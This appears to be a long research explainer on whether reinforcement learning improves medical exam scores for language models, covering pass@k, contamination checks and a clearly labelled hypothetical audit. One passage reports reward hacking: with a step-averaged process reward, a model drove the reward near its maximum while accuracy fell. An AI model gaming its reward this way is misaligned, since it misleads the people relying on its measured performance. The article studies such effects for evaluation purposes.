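A second set of mathematical results supports the same conclusion. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, ran the standard majority-vote method on five models. It improved all five on MATH-500, where answers are free-form. On the multiple-choice mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, it improved two models and made two worse, while the fifth, Qwen2.5-1.5B, fell from 39.5% to 10.9%, about what guessing among ten options would score.

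More rollouts don't solve the problem, as Wang, Wang and colleagues prove for questions with two possible answers. Let ρ be the chance that a rollout is correct and *m* the number of rollouts, which must be odd to avoid ties. If ρ differs from one half by at least γ, then

$$P(\text{wrong label}) \le e^{-2m\gamma^2} \ \text{ if } \rho > \tfrac12, \qquad P(\text{wrong label}) \ge 1 - e^{-2m\gamma^2} \ \text{ if } \rho < \tfrac12$$

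With 301 rollouts, a model that is right 60% of the time gets a wrong label at most 0.24% of the time, while a model that is right 40% of the time gets a wrong label at least 99.76% of the time. Extra rollouts make the label more stable, but the votes alone are not enough to tell whether it is right. With four options, a wrong answer can win with less than half of the votes. If 40% of rollouts choose one wrong answer, 30% choose the correct one and the rest are split between the other two, the label will usually be wrong.

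### What the process reward added

The process reward did much better, with an average gain of 10.5 points. It uses no answer key for the test questions, but Med-PRM's judgements draw on clinical guidelines and medical literature. A rollout earns the score of its weakest step, or nothing if no answer can be read. When Fan and colleagues used the average over all steps instead, the model learned to exploit the reward, which climbed almost to the maximum while accuracy on five-option MedQA ended 0.9 points below the base model's.

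The method's benefit also depends on model size. With Qwen3-4B, training with the process reward still beat sampling 16 answers from the untrained model and using Med-PRM to pick one. With Qwen3-1.7B, it did worse on three of the four tests. Fan and colleagues suggest that a very weak model can't produce better reasoning even when training encourages it to.

They also tested whether the gains carried over. After training on five-option MedQA, the model gained 9.4 points on the four-option version, 6.6 on DDXPlus and only 1.1 on MedMCQA, the other exam. The 9.4-point gain is weak evidence of transfer because the two MedQA versions share their questions, so the model had probably already trained on them.

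AlphaMed's smaller version started from the same Llama model, so these runs are the closest substitute for the control it lacks. AlphaMed scored 76.2% on MedQA, a reported gain of 17.5 points. If the base model's score were the 65.4% that Fan and colleagues measured on the four-option version, the gain would be 10.8 points.

Majority-vote training, which rewards consistent, readable answers without using the answer key, added 2.2 points. If the two sets of scores are comparable, greater consistency would explain about a fifth of the 10.8-point gain. The rest could come from medical knowledge learned from the key, clues in the options, or a skill that majority voting doesn't bring out. The model trained with the process reward reached 75.6% without the key, but its training used the test questions themselves.

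This comparison covers only Llama. Fan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with the majority-vote reward, and its most common answer was right 72.4% of the time on average, but they don't report its score before this training. So even this rough substitute for a control is missing for Qwen, the family that gained most from random rewards in mathematics.

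## Telling elicited knowledge from new ability

A gain can be genuine even if training added no medical knowledge and the model memorized no test answers. On the pregnancy question, a base model may have learned that doxycycline is a poor choice in pregnancy and still pick it, because it answers before taking the pregnancy into account. If training makes the model work through the case first, its score rises because training elicited knowledge it already had.

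Whether the gain carries over to new patients or new exams depends on what the base model knew. A habit of checking whether each drug is safe in pregnancy will help with new pregnant patients if the model already knows the drugs, but not with a drug released after pretraining. If the model instead learned a fact from the answer key, it will do better on cases that depend on that fact. A memorized test answer won't help with new patients or new exams. Med-RLVR's lead on MMLU-Pro's health questions, which were not in its training set, could come from eliciting what the base model already knew or from learning new facts.

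### Many attempts at the same question

Pass@k is the usual tool for telling the two apart. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Pass@k is the share of questions a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. With one attempt, this is ordinary accuracy, and with many, it indicates what share of the questions the model can answer at all. If training raises first-try accuracy but not pass@k at large k, it has mainly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce.

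Suppose a base model gets question A right in 10% of attempts and question B in 5%. After training, it gets A right 90% of the time and B never. Its average accuracy rises from 7.5% to 45%, but its pass@64 falls from 98% to 50%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks each question once, although it can now answer fewer questions.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and general image questions. The reinforcement-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On MinervaMath, a 32B base model led its reinforcement-trained version by about 9% at k = 128. Supervised training on a stronger model's worked answers did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

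Some of the base models' successes after many attempts could have been lucky, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 school mathematics problems that a base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of these problems, they found at least one correct line of reasoning.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, dispute the conclusion. They count an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct, with an 8B model judging the reasoning. By this measure, a trained 32B mathematics model scored higher than its base model at every k up to 1,024. However, the reasoning must also be complete to pass, which may favour a model that has learned to write out every step. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues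 that training can produce new ability. None of this evidence comes from medicine.

### Why multiple choice breaks the measure

Random guessing can produce a very high pass@k on multiple-choice exam questions. A model that knows no medicine and picks at random among four options has a pass@16 of 1 − (3/4)¹⁶, or about 99%.

| Attempts | Two options | Four options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 10% |
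| 4 | 94% | 68% | 34% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 90% | 57% |
| 16 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 81% |

A base model whose guesses vary will therefore appear to have nearly all the knowledge tested, so any later gain will look like elicitation. Training can also lower pass@k without removing any knowledge. If a base model picks randomly on 30 four-option questions, and training makes it repeat one arbitrary option for each, its pass@16 on those questions falls from 99% to about 25% only because its answers no longer vary. Majority-vote training has much the same effect.

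Open-ended answers remove most of the guessing, since few models will name nitrofurantoin by chance, but the grader must recognize every acceptable answer, which is difficult in medicine. Adding options to multiple-choice questions helps little unless the number of attempts also stays small, because even with ten options, a guesser has an 81% chance of picking the right answer at least once in 16 attempts.

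Another repair is to correct for chance. If g is the guesser's pass@k and P is the model's, a simple estimate of the share of questions the model can really answer is

$$\frac{P-g}{1-g}$$

This assumes the model guesses evenly on all the others. With four options and 16 attempts, 1 − g is 0.01, so the formula multiplies any error in P by about 100. With four attempts, the factor is about three.

*Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Wu and Sun, 2025) uses a stricter count called Reliable Pass@k. With k answers and C options, a question passes only if the correct option appears at least ⌈k/C⌉ + 2 times and the answers are fairly consistent, with an entropy below 0.8 log C. With 12 answers to a four-option question, at least five must be correct. A blind guesser would pass about 4% of such questions under both conditions, compared with 97% under ordinary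 pass@12. However, the stricter count misses knowledge that a model uses only rarely, which a large k was meant to find.

Checking the reasoning is the most direct repair, but it requires a judge who knows medicine. It also addresses a problem in the training itself. Wen and colleagues derive how strongly GRPO favours correct reasoning when the reward depends only on the answer. Let p be the share of rollouts with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. For large groups, the average advantage of a rollout with correct reasoning is

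$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever α is greater than β, but guessing raises β. With p = 0.5 and α = 0.9, the advantage is 0.85 if flawed reasoning succeeds 5% of the time, as it might in free-answer mathematics. If it succeeds 40% of the time, as it might with four options, the advantage is 0.52. Training still favours good reasoning on medical exams, just less strongly.

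### Separating vision, supervised training and reinforcement learning

The March 2026 study *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?* measured pass@k for models that read medical images. It tested them on MedMNIST-v2, a set of twelve image classification tasks in radiology, microscopy and visible-light photography. The study turned each task into multiple-choice questions with one option per class.

The study compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with two medical models: OctoMed, which had extensive supervised training, and QoQ-Med, which was trained with reinforcement learning. To test vision separately, the researchers froze the part of each model that processes images and trained a simple classifier on its output, a method called linear probing. The table gives the results for five tasks.

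| Task and number of classes | Qwen2.5-VL: probe / first answer | OctoMed: probe / first answer | QoQ-Med: probe / first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, 8 | 96.2% / 13.2% | 96.2% / 76.0% | 96.9% / 14.0% |
| Pathology slides, 9 | 89.1% / 26.5% | 93.4% / 64.5% | 88.5% / 34.1% |
| Retinal OCT scans, 4 | 84.3% / 32.6% | 91.1% / 82.8% | 84.8% / 28.7% |
| Pneumonia, 2 | 92.5% / 50.5% | 93.4% / 86.0% | 93.0% / 62.4% |
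| Abdominal organs, 11 | 85.3% / 14.4% | 89.0% / 18.7% | 85.5% / 10.9% |

On blood cells, a classifier trained on Qwen's visual signals got 96% right, while Qwen itself did about as well as guessing. OctoMed scored 76% with no better visual signals, so supervised training must have improved something other than vision. It may have taught the model new names for cells it could already distinguish, or helped it use names it already knew. The classifier's accuracy doesn't show which, because the classifier learned the names from labelled images.

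OctoMed had higher first-answer accuracy than Qwen on all twelve tasks and also had higher pass@k. QoQ-Med had higher first-answer accuracy than Qwen on only five tasks, and its pass@k was often lower than Qwen's. But different teams built the two medical models from different data, so these results don't isolate the effect of the training method.

In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers ran reinforcement learning themselves on three tasks (organs, pathology slides and retinal scans), starting once from Qwen and once from OctoMed. First-answer accuracy rose on the task used for training, but the starting pass@16 limited the gain. Training on one view of the abdominal organs often helped with other views but helped less with pneumonia. Training on one type of imaging barely changed accuracy on another. Pass@16 sometimes fell, especially in models that started from Qwen.

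The study concludes that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce, whereas supervised training extends what it can answer. The accuracy results fit this, and the poor transfer between types of imaging suggests that a gain may not carry over widely. The pass@16 results are harder to interpret because the paper describes no correction for chance. Random guessing would score about 78% on the organ task, 85% on pathology slides and 99% on retinal scans, so a fall in pass@16 could mean that the model had stopped guessing.

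The researchers then trained OctoMed with reinforcement learning on 8,000 questions from PMC-VQA, a set built from figures in medical articles. Its average score on six image tests rose from 62.2% to 64.9%. This gain fits their advice to use supervised training first and start reinforcement learning only once pass@k is high enough.

### When the knowledge is missing

Lin and colleagues used tasks based on health records, where many answers are hard to guess. They trained a 3B Llama model with GRPO on MedCalc-Bench, a clinical calculation test, using 12 rollouts per question. Accuracy rose from 9.7% to 41.3% without any worked examples. They also trained a second version, which first had supervised training on about 2,000 worked solutions.

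| Type of calculation | Questions for reinforcement learning | Before training | Reinforcement learning only | Worked solutions, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical measures | 4,836 | 15.8% | 86.3% | 81.3% |
| Laboratory values | 3,124 | 8.9% | 38.8% | 55.7% |
| Risk scores | 1,229 | 7.9% | 19.6% | 22.1% |
| Diagnosis | 387 | 8.3% | 35.0% | 63.3% |
| Dates | 240 | 1.7% | 35.0% | 53.3% |
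| Dosage conversion | 160 | 7.5% | 7.5% | 80.0% |
| Severity scores | 77 | 8.8% | 7.5% | 18.8% |

Dosage conversion is the clearest example of a task that reinforcement learning couldn't teach. A typical question asks for the intravenous prednisolone dose equivalent to an oral dose of cortisone, which requires a conversion factor. The base model's pass@12 on the training questions was 3.4%, so in about 97% of groups every rollout was wrong and GRPO had no correct answer to reinforce.

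The small number of dosage questions doesn't explain the failure, because the model gained 33 points on dates from only 240 questions. The worked solutions also covered the same 160 dosage questions, and supervised training on the full set of solutions raised the dosage score to 75% before any reinforcement learning. The model needed the conversion factors, and correct final answers alone didn't supply them.

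Across the seven types, pass@12 before training closely predicted the gain from reinforcement learning (R² = 0.91). But seven data points are few, and the types differed greatly in how many training questions they had. The scores also depend on MedCalc-Bench's original answer key, which has many errors, though no plausible number of wrong labels would hide a 70-point difference on dosage.

Some test questions on laboratory values, risk and severity also needed formulas that never appeared in training. The model with both kinds of training improved strongly on familiar formulas but did worse on unfamiliar ones, particularly for risk and severity. Its gain would therefore carry over to new patients who needed a familiar calculation, but much less to new calculations.

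Reinforcement learning can, in principle, teach a model new facts from exam questions. A model that doesn't know that nitrofurantoin suits the pregnant patient in a multiple-choice question may still guess it, and the reward for that guess could teach it the fact.

Another experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests that this may happen. The model had to classify patients as eligible for a clinical trial, excluded from it or irrelevant to it. Before training, its Reliable Pass@12 was 0% for eligible patients and 3% for irrelevant ones. Reinforcement learning alone raised its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, from 4 to 64 for eligible patients but lowered it from 29 to less than 1 for irrelevant ones. A low starting Pass@12 therefore predicted failure for irrelevant patients but not for eligible ones. However, part of the gain for eligible patients may come from the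 model choosing that class more often, since it almost stopped identifying irrelevant patients correctly.

### Knowledge-heavy and reasoning-heavy questions

Exam questions differ in how much reasoning they require beyond recalling a fact. In *Reasoning or Knowledge* (EACL 2026), Thapa, Wu and colleagues trained a classifier on MedXpertQA's labels to sort questions by this difference, then applied it to eleven medical test sets, including MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. It classed only 32.8% of the questions as reasoning-heavy.

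The boundary between reasoning-heavy questions and the rest is rough. The classifier agreed with the original labels on 81% of a held-out sample, and medically trained annotators agreed on 79%. Classifying questions by word count alone reached 72%, because reasoning-heavy questions tend to be long.

HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model trained with both supervised learning and reinforcement learning, scored 56.9% on knowledge-heavy questions and 44.8% on reasoning-heavy ones. This split is mainly relevant to the elicitation explanation, because if two thirds of exam questions need little more than a fact, a model can gain many points by using facts it already has, without getting better at working through cases. The split doesn't show whether a model is using general knowledge or recalling test answers. The gap is also weak evidence about the effects of medical training, since general models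 such as o4-mini have one too.

Scores for related models are more useful. All the models in this table are based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Version | Knowledge-heavy | Reasoning-heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, answering directly | 48.4% | 36.0% |
| Llama, prompted to reason step by step | 56.9% | 40.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1, supervised training only | 56.6% | 42.1% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1, with reinforcement learning | 56.9% | 44.8% |
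| Llama trained on the m23k set of worked answers | 60.5% | 47.1% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on hard reasoning questions | 63.6% | 49.0% |

On knowledge-heavy questions, a prompt alone raised Llama's score by 8.5 points, to the level of the fully trained HuatuoGPT-o1. That gain came from knowledge the model already had. On reasoning-heavy questions, the prompt accounted for about half of the difference between the two models.

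Reinforcement learning helped reasoning more than knowledge in one comparison, and knowledge more than reasoning in the other. HuatuoGPT-o1 with reinforcement learning scored 0.3 points higher on knowledge and 2.7 higher on reasoning than the supervised version. Thapa and colleagues had retrained the supervised version, so it may not be the exact model that reinforcement learning started from. In their own run, reinforcement learning on reasoning-heavy questions added 3.1 points on knowledge and 1.9 on reasoning, while supervised training on the same questions added nothing on knowledge and 2.0 on reasoning. The extra knowledge points could come from facts the model already knew, but the training questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA and a Spanish exam set, so the model may also have learned facts from the answer key.

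Thapa and colleagues also started each response with a wrong answer and an expression of doubt, to test whether the model would still reach the right one. HuatuoGPT-o1 then scored 45.2% with reinforcement learning and 32.6% without it, although the two versions were only one point apart on the ordinary test. The training seems to have made the model better at using its existing knowledge after a wrong start, an improvement that hardly shows in ordinary exam scores.

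### Image questions without the image

A model can also improve on questions about images without learning to read images. In *MedVLThinker*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL models with RLVR on either 16,512 text-only exam questions or 115,456 PMC-VQA questions with images. They tested both versions on six sets of image questions.

| Model | Before training | Text-only training | Image-and-text training |
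|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 49.1% | 53.2% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.5% | 54.9% | 53.7% |

Text-only training produced the larger average gain at both sizes. It can't have taught the models what a tumour or a fracture looks like. It may have improved their medical knowledge, their reasoning or their answer format, since the reward required both a correct answer and the right layout. Huang and colleagues attribute the weaker result for image training to the quality of PMC-VQA, whose questions GPT-3.5 had generated. Results also varied widely between benchmarks. Image training raised the 7B model's score by 6 points on PMC-VQA and lowered it by 8 on PathVQA.

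Zafar and Murali tested the released 7B models with correct, blank and mismatched images. This table gives the accuracy for each image type in that order, with 100 questions per test.

| Test | Before training | Text-only training | Image-and-text training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathVQA | 62 / 48 / 62% | 56 / 52 / 65% | 60 / 48 / 56% |
| PMC-VQA | 50 / 29 / 25% | 44 / 30 / 25% | 57 / 48 / 44% |
| SLAKE | 60 / 53 / 43% | 62 / 46 / 44% | 55 / 45 / 49% |
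| VQA-RAD | 54 / 44 / 45% | 63 / 51 / 49% | 63 / 44 / 46% |

With so few questions, many of the differences could be due to chance. On PathVQA, the text-trained model scored 9 points higher with the wrong images than with the right ones, but the 95% interval runs from 21 points higher with the wrong images to 5 points higher with the right ones.

The PMC-VQA result is more convincing. After image training, accuracy rose by 7 points with the correct image, but by 19 points with a blank or mismatched one. The model apparently learned to answer many of these questions from their text.

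Zafar and Murali also measured how often a model changed its answer when it received a different image. Averaged over the four tests, the rate fell from 48.2% to 39.8% after image training and was 50.0% after text-only training. They infer that the image-trained model ignored the image in the other 60.2% of cases, but an unchanged answer doesn't show this, because two images can have the same correct answer. If a question asks whether the liver is normal and both scans show a normal liver, a model that uses the images should answer "yes" both times.

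The text-trained model's error is harder to excuse in one of their examples, where they replaced an abdominal CT scan with a chest X-ray and asked whether the liver was normal. The model noted that a chest X-ray doesn't show the liver in detail, but still described the liver as normal.

A model that scores well above guessing without the image can get answers from the words alone. It may rely on language priors, which are expectations about what usually follows a given phrase. For example, the answer to questions about a common finding may usually be "yes", or only one option may fit the organ in the question. Many PathVQA and VQA-RAD questions have only two possible answers, so a model with accuracy near 50% on a blank image may just be guessing.

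On PMC-VQA, answer patterns explain the model's success without images better than memorization does. A model that had memorized the questions and answers would also succeed without the images. But before training, this model scored close to chance on the four-option questions with blank images, so it gave little sign of remembering the answers. Text-only training left that score almost unchanged, while training on other PMC-VQA questions raised it sharply. Researchers could check this explanation by writing new questions in the same style and testing the model on them with blank images.

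## Auditing one training run from start to finish

Suppose a team trains a 7B base model with GRPO on MedQA's training questions and other exam collections. The team reports that its MedQA score rose from 48% (611 of the 1,273 test questions) to 62% (789). This model and all its results are invented. Results from real models appear with the names of the people who published them.

The auditor has the weights from before and after training, the training questions, and enough computing power to repeat the training. Before starting, they write down which comparisons they will make and how large a difference must be to count, because an audit involves so many comparisons that one of them would otherwise probably support whatever they already believed. Chaudhry (2026) did this in *Is It RL or Data?*, a study of GRPO on counting problems. A difference counted only if it was more than twice the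 standard deviation between training runs and went in the same direction on a second, harder test.

### Re-measuring the baseline

The auditor first reruns both models with the same prompt, the same tolerant grader and the same generous length limit. The way questions are asked can affect scores a lot. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of asking 21 models the same questions. The older prompt included a sample answer, which biased models towards its letter. The new method used a simpler instruction and, where possible, restricted the output to valid answers. With the new method, Qwen3.5-9B rose from 42.9% to 63.1%, and Meditron3-70B, a medical model, rose from 16.8% to 55.8%. Meditron3's first score was worse than guessing, since the questions have five options. Llama-3.3-70B, however, lost 0.6 points. Because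 the effect differs so much between models, the auditor can't correct the old scores by a fixed amount and has to rerun both models.

The order of the answer options can also change the score. Warner and colleagues found that Grok 4's scores on M-ARC, a small medical test, varied by 11 points when they shuffled the options and by 2 points when they repeated the test with the order fixed. The limit on answer length can lower the trained model's score, because training may lengthen its answers. In Chaudhry's hardest test, 20% to 55% of the answers from GRPO-trained models reached the limit and scored zero.

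In the invented audit, the base model now scores 53% and the trained model still scores 62%. The gain is 9 points, so 5 of the original 14 came from how the team had measured the base model. Shuffling the options changes the gain by less than a point.

### Removing overlap with the training questions

Next, the auditor compares every test question with every training question. They search for long runs of shared words, then for questions with similar meaning, and check the possible matches by reading them. They find 40 test questions with a near-copy in the training set, probably from one of the added collections. The base model got 21 of these right and the trained model got 37.

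Without them, 1,233 questions remain. The base model scores 53.0% on these and the trained model 61.0%, so the gain falls from 9 points to 8. This removes only the overlap with the reinforcement-learning questions. The base model may still have seen some of the remaining questions in pretraining.

### Probing for memorization

To look for memorized questions, the auditor repeats Li and colleagues' test, which removes an answer option and asks the model to supply it. The model succeeds on 20% of the MedQA questions and on 5% of questions from an exam held after its training data ends, where it can only be guessing. The auditor therefore estimates that the model has memorized about 15% of MedQA.

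The new questions are needed to interpret the probe. Lasik and colleagues applied a contamination quiz to the 2015, 2020 and 2026 editions of two Polish exams. For Llama-3.3-70B, the estimated contamination was 17.5% to 18% for the 2015 editions and 13.5% to 18% for the 2026 ones. The model came out in December 2024, so it can't have seen the 2026 questions. An auditor who tested only the 2015 editions might have reported that the model had seen nearly a fifth of their questions.

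The invented base model correctly answers 80% of the questions that the probe flags. If it is equally accurate on the 15% of questions whose answers it has stored, recall can add at most 0.15 × (1 − 0.80) = 3 percentage points to its accuracy. The true limit is higher if the probe missed stored answers.

The auditor also checks which questions produced the gain by matching each question's probe result to the model's score on it, as Nananukul and Kejriwal did. The trained model gained 10 points on the flagged questions and 7.5 on the others. Because only a fifth of the questions were flagged, they accounted for 2 of the 8 points gained overall. But the base model had missed few of the flagged questions, and training cut those misses by half, compared with about 14% for the other questions. One would expect this from recall, although flagged questions may also be easier to learn.

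### How much could be chance

A test is a sample of the questions that an examiner could have asked. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the 95% interval around its score extends in each direction by about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For MedQA's 1,273 questions at 60%, this gives the 2.7 points mentioned earlier. For 818 questions at 50%, it is 3.4 points.

These margins are too wide for comparing two models on the same questions, because both models find many of the same questions easy or hard. A paired test uses only the questions on which they differ. Suppose that the trained model got 210 questions right that the base model had missed, and missed 112 that the base model had got right. The net gain is 98 questions out of 1,233. If *g* is the number gained and *l* the number lost, the standard error of the gain is

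$$\frac{\sqrt{g+l-(g-l)^2/n}}{n}$$

This gives 1.4 points, so the 95% interval for the 8-point gain is about 2.8 points either way. Treating the two scores as unrelated would have given 3.9 points either way. McNemar's test uses the same counts to calculate the probability that 322 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 210 to 112, which is close to zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting paired differences and their standard errors, and gives a formula for choosing the number of questions in advance.

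Asking each of the 1,273 questions ten times reduces the noise in the model's answers but not the uncertainty from which questions happened to be on the test, so the 12,730 answers are not equivalent to 12,730 separate questions. According to *evalci* (2026), a software package for such comparisons, standard errors that account for repeated answers can be more than three times the usual ones. The same problem arises when several questions describe the same patient.

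### Comparing the gain on an old and a fresh test

The auditor now tests both models on 818 questions first published after the base model's training data was collected.

| Invented results | Base model | Trained model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, near-copies removed (1,233 questions) | 53.0% | 61.0% | 8.0 points |
| Fresh test (818 questions) | 45.0% | 50.0% | 5.0 points |

The base model does worse on the fresh test, but that alone says nothing about training. The comparison that matters is between the two gains. If *B* is the base model's score and *T* the trained model's, the difference-in-differences is

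$$D = (T_{\text{old}} - B_{\text{old}}) - (T_{\text{fresh}} - B_{\text{fresh}})$$

Here *D* is 8 − 5 = 3 points, the part of the gain that appeared on MedQA but not on the fresh test.

The estimate of *D* is also very uncertain. If the trained model correctly answers 130 fresh questions that it missed before training, and misses 89 that it used to get right, the margin on the fresh gain is 3.5 points. The two tests contain different questions, so the auditor can't pair them, and the margin on *D* grows to about 4.5 points. The true value could be anywhere from −1.5 to 7.5. Even with unlimited fresh questions, the margin would still be 2.8 points, because MedQA has a limited number of questions.

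Interpreting *D* as recall also assumes that the two tests are equally hard and that, without leakage, training would improve scores on both equally. If the fresh test has more questions that are far too hard for a 7B model, training will improve scores less on that test even if nothing leaked. Matching the questions by difficulty reduces this problem.

| Difficulty (invented) | Gain on MedQA | Share of MedQA | Share of fresh test |
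|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 points | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate | 9 points | 40% | 40% |
| Hard | 4 points | 20% | 40% |

If MedQA had the fresh test's mix of questions, the gain on it would have been 0.2 × 9 + 0.4 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7 points, so *D* falls from 3 points to 2. Matching by topic works the same way. If the training questions were mostly about cardiology and MedQA has more cardiology than the fresh test, the auditor compares the gains within each specialty.

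Difficulty ratings should come from people. A language model may find old questions easy because it has memorized them, and matching questions on its error rate would then hide the effect the auditor is looking for. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026), in *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, used student results collected by a Japanese preparatory school. They called a question easy if at least 90% of students got it right and difficult if fewer than 70% did. By this measure, 59.5% of questions on the 2025 Japanese licensing exam were easy, compared with 50.6% in 2019, so even two editions of the same exam may need to be matched for difficulty.

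MedQA's test questions resemble its training questions, and matching can't change that. A model trained on MedQA may learn habits specific to that exam, which would raise *D* without any recall. A better design compares old and new editions of an exam that the team didn't use for training.

*Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) provides the numbers for a real comparison of this kind, between Gemma-3-27B and its medical version, MedGemma-27B, on the Spanish residency exam (MIR). MedGemma scored 2.7 points lower than Gemma on the 2018 to 2024 exams and 1.0 point higher on the next exam, which was held after both models came out. *D* is therefore −2.7 − 1.0 = −3.7 points, with a margin of roughly 5 points. Medical training did not give MedGemma any visible advantage on questions that had been public for years. But, as with the smaller MedGemma,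 this comparison doesn't test reinforcement learning alone, and the models answered in Spanish without reasoning first.

### Where to find fresh questions

National exams are the closest substitute for MedQA, because examiners write them for doctors and publish an answer key. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tested four models released in 2025 on MIR exams, including the latest, held on 24 January 2026. The models predate that exam, so they could not have seen it in training. All four scored 1.2 to 4.9 points higher on it than on the older exams. The researchers found no sign of memorization, but they caution that a single new exam can't separate the effect of easier questions from that of less memorization. The 2026 exam had only 194 scorable questions, so a score near 77% has a margin of error of about 6 points.

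Lasik and colleagues' collection includes 2026 editions of the Polish final exams for doctors and dentists, some of them in English. The exams are public, so protection against contamination again depends on how recent they are. The team also searched the web for the questions and found that the doctors' final exam had limited exposure.

Liu, Okuhara and colleagues compared the 2019 and 2025 Japanese exams. They checked that the ministry had released the 2025 questions and answers, on 28 April 2025, after the models' stated training cutoffs. They also turned off web search and memory, and started a new chat for each question or linked set of questions. But candidates had sat the exam in February, and one model had a March cutoff. Someone could have posted the questions before that cutoff, so the exam date is safer to compare with training cutoffs. None of the four models scored significantly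 differently on the two exams, but all of them scored above 95% overall, which left less room for a difference to show than there would probably be with a 7B model.

Other researchers keep writing new questions. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turned case reports from the first half of 2025 into 6,605 questions with ten options each, with updates planned twice a year. A language model wrote the questions, and 239 physicians helped check them, rejecting any with a possible flaw. The reports' publication dates guard against leakage only for models whose training data ends before the reports were published, so an auditor would need a later release for a model with a 2026 cutoff. About 42% of the questions also require reading an image or a table, so a text-only model can't answer all of them.

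*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects cases every week from online medical communities where verified physicians reply. Each case has a date, so an auditor can select those posted after a model's cutoff. A grading model scores free-text answers against a checklist, so a gain in points isn't directly comparable with a gain on MedQA. The same applies to *BioPulse-QA* (2026), which periodically adds free-text questions from new biomedical documents.

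Models often score lower on the newest cases in these sets. GPT-5 scored up to 45.0% on LiveClin-style cases from before its training cutoff and nearly 10 points less on later ones. On LiveMedBench, 84% of 38 models did significantly worse on cases from after their cutoffs. Yan, Ji and colleagues think this confirms a widespread risk of contamination. But they also found that giving the models relevant documents recovered much of the loss, which suggests that missing knowledge caused a large part of it. Comparing gains from training avoids some of this ambiguity, since outdated knowledge lowers the scores of both the base model and the trained one.

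No single national exam would supply the 818 fresh questions in the hypothetical audit. The auditor would have to pool questions from several exams, check any translations, and confirm that every question is newer than both the pretraining data and the reinforcement-learning data.

### Changing the reward

The auditor now trains the base model again with other rewards, using the cleaned questions and keeping all other settings the same. For the wrong-letter reward, a clinician first excludes any of the three wrong options that could be defended as correct. The auditor then picks one of the remaining wrong options at random for each question and keeps it throughout training. The auditor does three runs with each reward, each with a different seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training.

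| Reward (invented results) | Gain on MedQA in three runs | Average | Average gain on fresh test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct letter | 7, 8 and 9 points | 8 points | 5 points |
| Format-only | 1, 1.5 and 2 points | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Random | 3, 0 and −3 points | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong letter | −5, −6 and −10 points | −7 points | −6 points |

A format-only reward reproduces 1.5 points of the 8-point gain, so about 6.5 points depended on the correct answer key. The losses in the wrong-letter runs show only that the key can change the model's answers. If the auditor had trained with the random reward only once, they might have reported a 3-point gain or a 3-point loss.

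Chaudhry's counting experiment is a small, real, non-medical example. The base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, scored 67.3%. It scored 78.7% after training with a reward for correct answers, 63.7% with a format-only reward, and 47.7% with a random reward. Each of these two controls was run only once. Training used only one update per batch of answers, so clipping could not have produced a gain from random rewards.

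The auditor's results also depend on how the model chooses each word. The format-only scores above come from always taking the most likely next word. When the model sampled its answers instead, format-only training raised average accuracy from 42.5% to 60.3%. The auditor should therefore choose one method before seeing any results and use it for every run.

### Repeating the run with new seeds and another model family

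With three runs at 7, 8 and 9 points, the standard deviation is 1 point, and the 95% interval for the average is about 2.5 points either way. The interval is wide, even though the results agree closely, because there are only three runs.

Published estimates of run-to-run variation differ widely. In *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, three GRPO runs per model on MedQA had standard deviations of about half a point. Chaudhry's main GRPO runs had standard deviations of 0.5 to 3.9 points, depending on the training questions. With the easiest questions, the three scores ranged from 70.0% to 77.7%. Re-evaluating a model on a different machine changed its score by up to 2.3 points.

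Close agreement between seeds doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions, because every run is tested on the same ones. In *Ontology Concept Overlap*, GRPO beat supervised fine-tuning by 2 points on Phi-3-mini, four times the standard deviation between seeds. But with only 500 test questions, the 95% interval for the gain ran from −3 to 7 points and McNemar's test gave p = 0.41, so the gain could easily have been due to chance.

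Training can also fail completely. The Qwen2.5-7B collapse mentioned earlier happened between steps 250 and 500 at each of three learning rates, although the same paper's two smaller models trained without trouble. The paper attributes the collapse to how its recipe applied the penalty for moving away from the reference model. An auditor who gets one collapse in three runs should report it, because averaging only the other two would make the method look more reliable than it was.

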